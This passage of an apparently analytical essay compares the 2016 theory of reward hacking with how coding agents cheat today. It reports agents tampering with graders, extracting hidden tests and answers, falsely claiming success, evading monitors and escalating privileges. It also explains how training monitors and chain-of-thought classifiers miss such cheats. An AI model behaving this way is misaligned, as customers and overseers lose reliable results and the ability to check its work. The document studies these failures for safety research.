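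Rogero reports that Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same supporting software, and that METR did not consider the results a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR designed its time horizon to measure what models can do and didn't base it on a theory of reward hacking. The result still fits the old idea of a proxy diverging from its target, and here the divergence harms the evaluator. If a model rarely cheated, the three treatments of cheating would give almost the same number, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

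### Real coding sessions

Benchmarks can't show how often customers encounter reward hacking. Transluce, a research organisation, looked for it in SWE-chat, a collection of transcripts from real coding work, and published its findings in August 2026. According to Rogero, Transluce searched for "overselling", where an agent lies about having succeeded, and "monitor evasion", where it weakens a process meant to check its work. Both were common, and nearly 2% of the transcripts contained cases that Transluce rated severe, meaning flagrant or highly consequential.

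These categories match the customer's situation better than a test score does, because a customer relies on the agent's report and whatever checks are in place. Overselling is also a real example of gaming the customer's belief, which the reply to Byrnes treated as borderline.

The rate of severe cases measures overselling, not how often agents special-case their tests. An agent that hard-codes an answer and admits it in its report isn't overselling. If an agent instead writes a broken program without special-casing the tests and claims that it works, Transluce would count the false claim, while *ImpossibleBench* and *EVILGENIE* would record only a failed test.

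## Whether the older theory predicted the behaviour or guided the response

A laboratory can count how often its agents cheat without a theory of why they do it, so the 2016 research may have given developers only a name for the behaviour. It contributed more if it predicted what coding agents would do, or if developers used its advice to stop the cheating. Both can be checked against the six causes of reward hacking and ten possible remedies that Amodei and colleagues listed, eight years before a system card first mentioned the subject.

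### Six causes

| Cause given in 2016 | What it means | Counterpart in coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | The reward depends on an incomplete view of the result | Three tests check only three inputs |
| Complicated systems | More complex agents have more flaws to exploit | Agents find new routes to published repairs |
| Abstract rewards | An agent can fool a learned model that judges an abstract quality | Longer code impresses a judging model |
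| Goodhart's law | A measure stops tracking the goal once a system optimises it | Pass rates stay high while honest success falls |
| Feedback loops | Part of the reward amplifies itself | No clear counterpart |
| Environmental embedding | Some physical device computes the reward, so an agent may be able to reach it | Agents replace the grading function |

Environmental embedding is the most impressive entry. The mathematics of reinforcement learning treats the reward as something that arrives from the environment. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a sensor or a set of transistors has to compute it, so an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with the device. They thought this form of reward hacking would be particularly difficult to avoid. A coding agent has that range, since it can edit files and run programs, sometimes on the machine that grades it. o3 tampered in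 this way when it replaced METR's grading function with one that always reported success.

The entry on complicated systems has also held up well. Amodei and colleagues expected workable hacks to multiply as agents and their strategies became more complex, just as bugs multiply as a program grows. Rogero describes an example from March 2026, when Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which web research test it was taking, then looked online for the answers and decoded them. It succeeded twice and failed in sixteen other runs. The mixed results on whether stronger models cheat more do not count against the 2016 claim, which concerns whether a workable hack exists, not how often agents use one.

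Abstract rewards matter where developers have no tests to run. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes training models to build web pages while a judging model scored the code and screenshots. The models learned to write longer and longer styling code and scripts, which raised their scores. When the judge instead clicked through the page in a browser, the code's length stayed stable and results on test tasks improved.

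Feedback loops are a poor match for reward hacking by coding agents. The 2016 example is an advertising program that shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular still. With tests as the reward, a passing attempt gets 1 however many attempts have already passed. Training can make cheating more common, but the reward for it stays the same. Under GRPO, the advantage of a passing attempt even shrinks as passes become more common.

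Five of the six causes therefore have a counterpart, but the match is less impressive than it sounds because the causes are broad and overlap. Stored answers fit both partially observed goals and Goodhart's law. An agent that deleted its tests or flattered its grader would also have fitted the list. A developer who read the list in 2023 would have known to expect reward hacking, but not which form to look for first.

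Amodei and colleagues made riskier predictions in some remarks around the list. They expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. METR's impression was that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, but later benchmarks give conflicting results on the trend. Amodei and colleagues also warned that reward hacking could go undetected inside a larger system, and user testing did miss the special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

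Finally, they wrote that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". Events at OpenAI in July 2026 look like a case of this. According to Rogero, the company removed the administrator privileges its models had gained on an internal system, fixed the flaws they had exploited and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to pass messages through the same system. Shortly afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks. But language models can also stop readily. A strict prompt cut GPT-5's cheating on altered contest problems from 92% to 1%. The theory gave no reason to expect a prompt to have this effect, because the agents imagined in 2016 had no instructions to read.

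### What the theory missed

The older theory's largest omission is the possibility that an agent might be able to describe the intended behaviour and cheat anyway. The causes given in 2016 mostly explain why designers struggle to put their intentions into a formula.

Later theorists partly filled this gap. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) has a section on "situationally-aware reward hacking", which concerns models that can use knowledge about their own training. It also gives the hypothetical example of a model that is rewarded for developing widely used software and responds by designing addictive interfaces or biasing users' feedback. Coding agents did something simpler when they stored the answers to their tests, but the paper had treated the model's knowledge as part of the problem two years before the first system card on reward hacking.

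*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate* suggests that current models probably understand that their hacks go against what the user wants, and that this understanding might help stop them. It recommends that researchers outside the labs look for ways to make such a model stop hacking without first having to detect each hack. The proposal relies on the model's understanding of what the user wants, so it would make no sense for the CoastRunners boat.

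Amodei and colleagues also did not say that an agent would try to do the task honestly and cheat after repeated failures. Their definition mentions an "easy" solution, and a solution is easy only in comparison with another, so a careful reader could have inferred that agents are more likely to cheat on hard tasks, but they did not draw that inference themselves. In March 2025, OpenAI published reasoning from its training runs that shows this shift from honest attempts to cheating. In one excerpt that Rogero reprints, the model writes "Still timeouts" and immediately turns to the "simplest hack".

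Third, the older theory did not say that cheating would carry over to settings without a reward. An agent that pursues only reward has no reason to cheat a customer who gives it none. Amodei and colleagues discussed how systems behave outside their training environment in a separate chapter, but their concern there was that a robot trained in an office might make dangerous mistakes in a factory, and they did not connect this with reward hacking. By June 2024, Anthropic was testing a related connection by trying to lead Claude gradually towards changing its own reward function, so some researchers were a few months ahead of the system cards on this point.

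### Ten remedies beside current practice

Amodei and colleagues called their remedies preliminary and did not expect any of them to fully solve the problem. Most resemble methods in current work on coding agents, though sometimes only slightly.

| Remedy suggested in 2016 | Nearest current practice | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward functions: a grader that actively looks for its own mistakes | A monitor that developers update as agents find new tricks | Close |
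| Model lookahead: penalise a plan to change the reward before the agent carries it out | Reading the chain of thought for plans to cheat | Slight |
| Adversarial blinding: stop the agent from learning how its reward arises | Hidden tests | Same aim, simpler method |
| Careful engineering: testing, formal proofs and isolation of the grader | Separate containers and restored test files | Close |
| Reward capping: limit the highest possible reward | Pass marks for speed | Close |
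| Counterexample resistance: train learned graders on cases that fool them | Judges that use a web page instead of reading its code | Slight |
| Multiple rewards: combine several measures | Checking both correctness and speed | Close |
| Reward pretraining: train the grader in advance and then fix it | Reward models that score code without running tests | Partial |
| Variable indifference: make the agent indifferent to certain things, such as its reward function | No clear counterpart | None |
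| Trip wires: plant a weakness and watch it | Benchmarks with planted shortcuts | Close |

Of the remedies proposed in the older theory, careful engineering most closely matches current practice, but it is also the least distinctive. Amodei and colleagues suggested isolating the agent from its reward signal with a sandbox, an approach from computer security. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, the tests for each step run in a separate container on a copy of the agent's files, so an agent that edits the tests in its own folder does not change the ones used to score it.

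The same benchmark combines two other remedies. When the task is to make a program faster, the reward is

r = c × v,

where c is 1 if the program's outputs pass the correctness check, v is 1 if the speedup exceeds that of a reference solution, and each is otherwise 0. Multiplying two such scores gives the same result as taking the smaller one, which is among the ways of combining rewards that Amodei and colleagues proposed. The pass mark also caps the reward, so a program that appears to take no time at all earns no more than one that just beats the reference.

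The cap removes the incentive to fake an absurd speed, but an agent that can't reach the pass mark honestly still gains by faking it. Amodei and colleagues similarly warned that capping the reward would not stop a robot from closing its eyes. The design is poor evidence of their influence, though, since anyone who times programs would also want to check that the outputs are right.

Hidden tests raise the same difficulty. Adversarial blinding was a proposal to train a system so that it could not learn about chosen parts of its environment. A developer who hides tests only keeps a file out of the agent's reach, as organisers of programming contests do with human contestants. Gabor and colleagues also found that adding hidden tests to a judging model does little to improve the detection of cheats.

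Variable indifference describes almost exactly what a developer wants, which is an agent that tries to pass the tests by repairing the program and has no interest in changing the tests. Amodei and colleagues explained this aim but not how to achieve it. Developers get part of the benefit when they restore the original test files before grading, because edits to those files then don't affect the result, whatever the agent is trying to do.

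Reward pretraining is harder to recommend now than it was in 2016. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reviews evidence that tests both reject correct programs and accept wrong ones. One answer it names is to use reward models that score an agent's work without running hidden tests. A developer who trains such a model in advance faces the problem of abstract rewards again. Amodei and colleagues noted another drawback, that a grader fixed in advance can't learn anything further.

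In 2022, Skalse and colleagues concluded that, because almost no proxy is completely safe, developers must limit the policies available to the agent, limit the amount of optimisation, or use methods that do not optimise a reward. Blocking an agent's access to the internet is one way to limit its policies.

### The advice in the Claude 3.7 card

Anthropic's advice from February 2025 is the best place to look for remedies that came from watching agents. Anthropic reported that changes to its training had significantly reduced special-casing in typical use, without explaining what the changes were. For customers who still had trouble, it suggested a system prompt that asks for robust, general solutions, and three warning signs to monitor:

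- many rounds of editing and testing on a single file
- comments in the code that suggest special handling of a test
- unexpected changes to test files.

The 2016 list contains nothing like the prompt, because the agents of that time could not be given instructions in words. Watching for changes to test files is ordinary code review. It resembles a trip wire, except that nobody introduced the weakness deliberately.

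Comments are a useful sign only because Claude 3.7 Sonnet often labelled its special cases, and a model that stopped labelling them would escape notice. The repeated editing is more interesting because it shows that the agent is stuck. A developer could not have learned this warning sign from the 2016 paper.

Anthropic's classifiers, which had found the behaviour in training transcripts, do have a precedent in *Concrete Problems*, in the chapter on scalable oversight rather than the one on reward hacking. That chapter covers how to supervise a system when thorough checks are too demanding to make every time. Amodei and colleagues noted that thorough oversight might recognise reward hacking that a simpler measure rewards. Running a classifier on every transcript and having people check what it flags is one way to spread limited human attention.

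Classifiers that rely on a model's reasoning can miss a lot of reward hacking. According to Rogero, Thaman found no explicit rationale in the chain of thought in 28% of reward hacking episodes. In Anthropic's experiment on hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the type of hint labelled "reward hacking" in its reasoning in 0% of cases on both sets of questions.

Two newer remedies also have no precursor in the 2016 list. One lets the agent stop or hand a faulty task to a person. The other, inoculation prompting, permits the hack during training. That would have seemed perverse to anyone working from the list, because every entry in it tries to prevent, discourage or expose the hack.

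### The Qwen Team's monitor and its limits

*The Verification Horizon* gives the most detailed public account of a current remedy. The Qwen Team had removed known leaks from its training tasks, but agents still found published fixes, so the team added a monitor when training one model.

1. The monitor records the agent's commands, its use of the network and the files that it opens or edits.
2. It compares the record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original repair.
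3. If the record matches a high-risk pattern, the training program reduces the reward.
4. After each stretch of training, another AI agent reviews a sample of recent attempts, and the team add any recurring new tricks to the list.

The team tested the model with and without this training on three versions of SWE-bench. The last row of the table is the sum of the two kinds of pass.

| Average over three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
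|---|---|---|
| Attempts that the monitor flagged | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed, but flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed and not flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor passed the tests more often, so an evaluator who looked only at the tests would have preferred it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since the model trained with the monitor did better at what the team wanted, mainly because far more of its attempts were unflagged. Among unflagged attempts, the pass rate hardly differed, at about 65% without the monitor and 61% with it.

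One weakness of the result is that the monitor that penalised the model in training also decided which passes were clean. If the model had learned to cheat in ways the monitor does not recognise, those cheats would count as honest passes. METR warned about this in 2025 and suggested that developers use a monitor to find the exploit, then repair the scoring program instead of punishing the model. The reviewing agent in step 4 reduces the danger, but it can add only the tricks it notices. Having people who know the projects read a sample of unflagged passes would be a better check.

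The monitor is also the measure most similar to adversarial reward functions. Amodei and colleagues wanted a grader that responds to attempts to game it and is more powerful than the agent. They compared it to generative adversarial networks, pairs of models that improve by competing with each other. The Qwen Team make the same comparison and conclude that the grader must keep improving along with the agent. They cite Skalse and colleagues but not *Concrete Problems*, so they may have taken the idea from the work on adversarial networks, which Amodei and colleagues also cite.

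The team's main claim is that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve. They want a grader that is fast enough for training, covers what people want and is hard to game, and they think existing graders usually meet two of these three requirements. Tests are fast and fairly hard to game but cover little of what a user wants. A model used as a judge covers more, but a stronger model can exploit it. Human experts are reliable but too slow for training.

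Agents are still far from being good judges of whole software projects. The Qwen Team asked an evaluating agent to score up to four versions of the same project. With the best set of instructions, the version it ranked highest was also the best by the project's original tests 67% of the time. In earlier trials, the evaluator sometimes repaired the code before grading it or explained away failing tests. The team improved its grading by adding rules, but when they added still more, agreement with the original tests fell to 60%.

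These trials support the claim better than the team's theoretical arguments do. The team call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimising an imperfect objective and cite Skalse and colleagues, who proved that a policy which scores better may do worse at the intended task, but did not prove that training will find such a policy. The team also cite Rice's theorem, which says that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program, but a grader only has to be right about the programs it is given.

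*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, also finds that how well developers can verify behaviour often limits the training of research and coding agents more than what the models can do. Rogero concludes that nobody has a solution that keeps working as models rapidly improve. The researchers of 2016 didn't have one either, so developers could not have taken one from their work.

### What a name contributes

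The best argument that the name was useful is that people who had it responded differently to cheating. The researchers who saw GenProg cheat lacked the name, and they patched the loophole and moved on. AI laboratories, which had it, reported their cases quickly and then looked for more. Anthropic wrote less than a page on the subject in February 2025 but 13 pages in May, when it listed "reward hacking" among the specific risks it evaluated.

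A shared name and a catalogue of old cases help engineers recognise a new case sooner and give classifiers a category to detect. The name also let researchers at METR, NIST and universities see that they were working on the same problem as the laboratories.

The comparison with GenProg is not entirely fair, though, because AI laboratories have more staff and money than a university project and were already publishing system cards. They might have reported the behaviour just as quickly if they had called it "overfitting to tests".

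Engineers would arguably have found and fixed failing code without the term "reward hacking". A customer who receives a program that works only on the test inputs will eventually complain, and METR points out that developers lose money when their models do this. Most of the fixes are also ordinary. Xiaomi's developers deleted later versions from the project histories because agents were copying the answers, and they did not need a theory of reward to recognise the problem. Any careful evaluator who learned that agents were cheating would think of using hidden tests and separate containers.

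This argument is convincing for individual loopholes but weaker for what happens after an engineer closes one. GenProg's users also fixed their loopholes, and they stopped there. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic instead asked whether a model that learns to cheat on tests also becomes more willing to deceive people or sabotage research, and inoculation prompting became useful as a response to what they found. Someone who thought of stored answers as a bug in one training task would have had little reason to run that experiment. The older concept therefore probably helped research and reporting more than it helped engineers with the everyday work of repairing graders.

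The most useful internal records for testing this would be dated messages from the days when staff first saw special-casing, and the successive versions of the instructions they gave their classifiers. If "reward hacking" was in those instructions before anyone had seen a case in a coding agent, the concept helped staff find it. If they first wrote about "hard-coded tests" and changed the wording when they drafted the system card, the name came afterwards. Records of the repairs would show whether anyone consulted the older literature or fixed the script without it.

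The closest public evidence is the Claude 3.7 card, where Anthropic listed reward hacking among the kinds of reasoning to monitor. This is some evidence that the concept helped, but the card does not record whether staff had already seen special-casing when they wrote the list. OpenAI's published excerpts show what its models wrote while cheating, but not where its engineers got the term.

Developers could also say what they remember. Their memories would be most useful if they could name a particular paper or colleague, because anyone who has since read the 2016 definition may struggle to recall how they saw the behaviour before.
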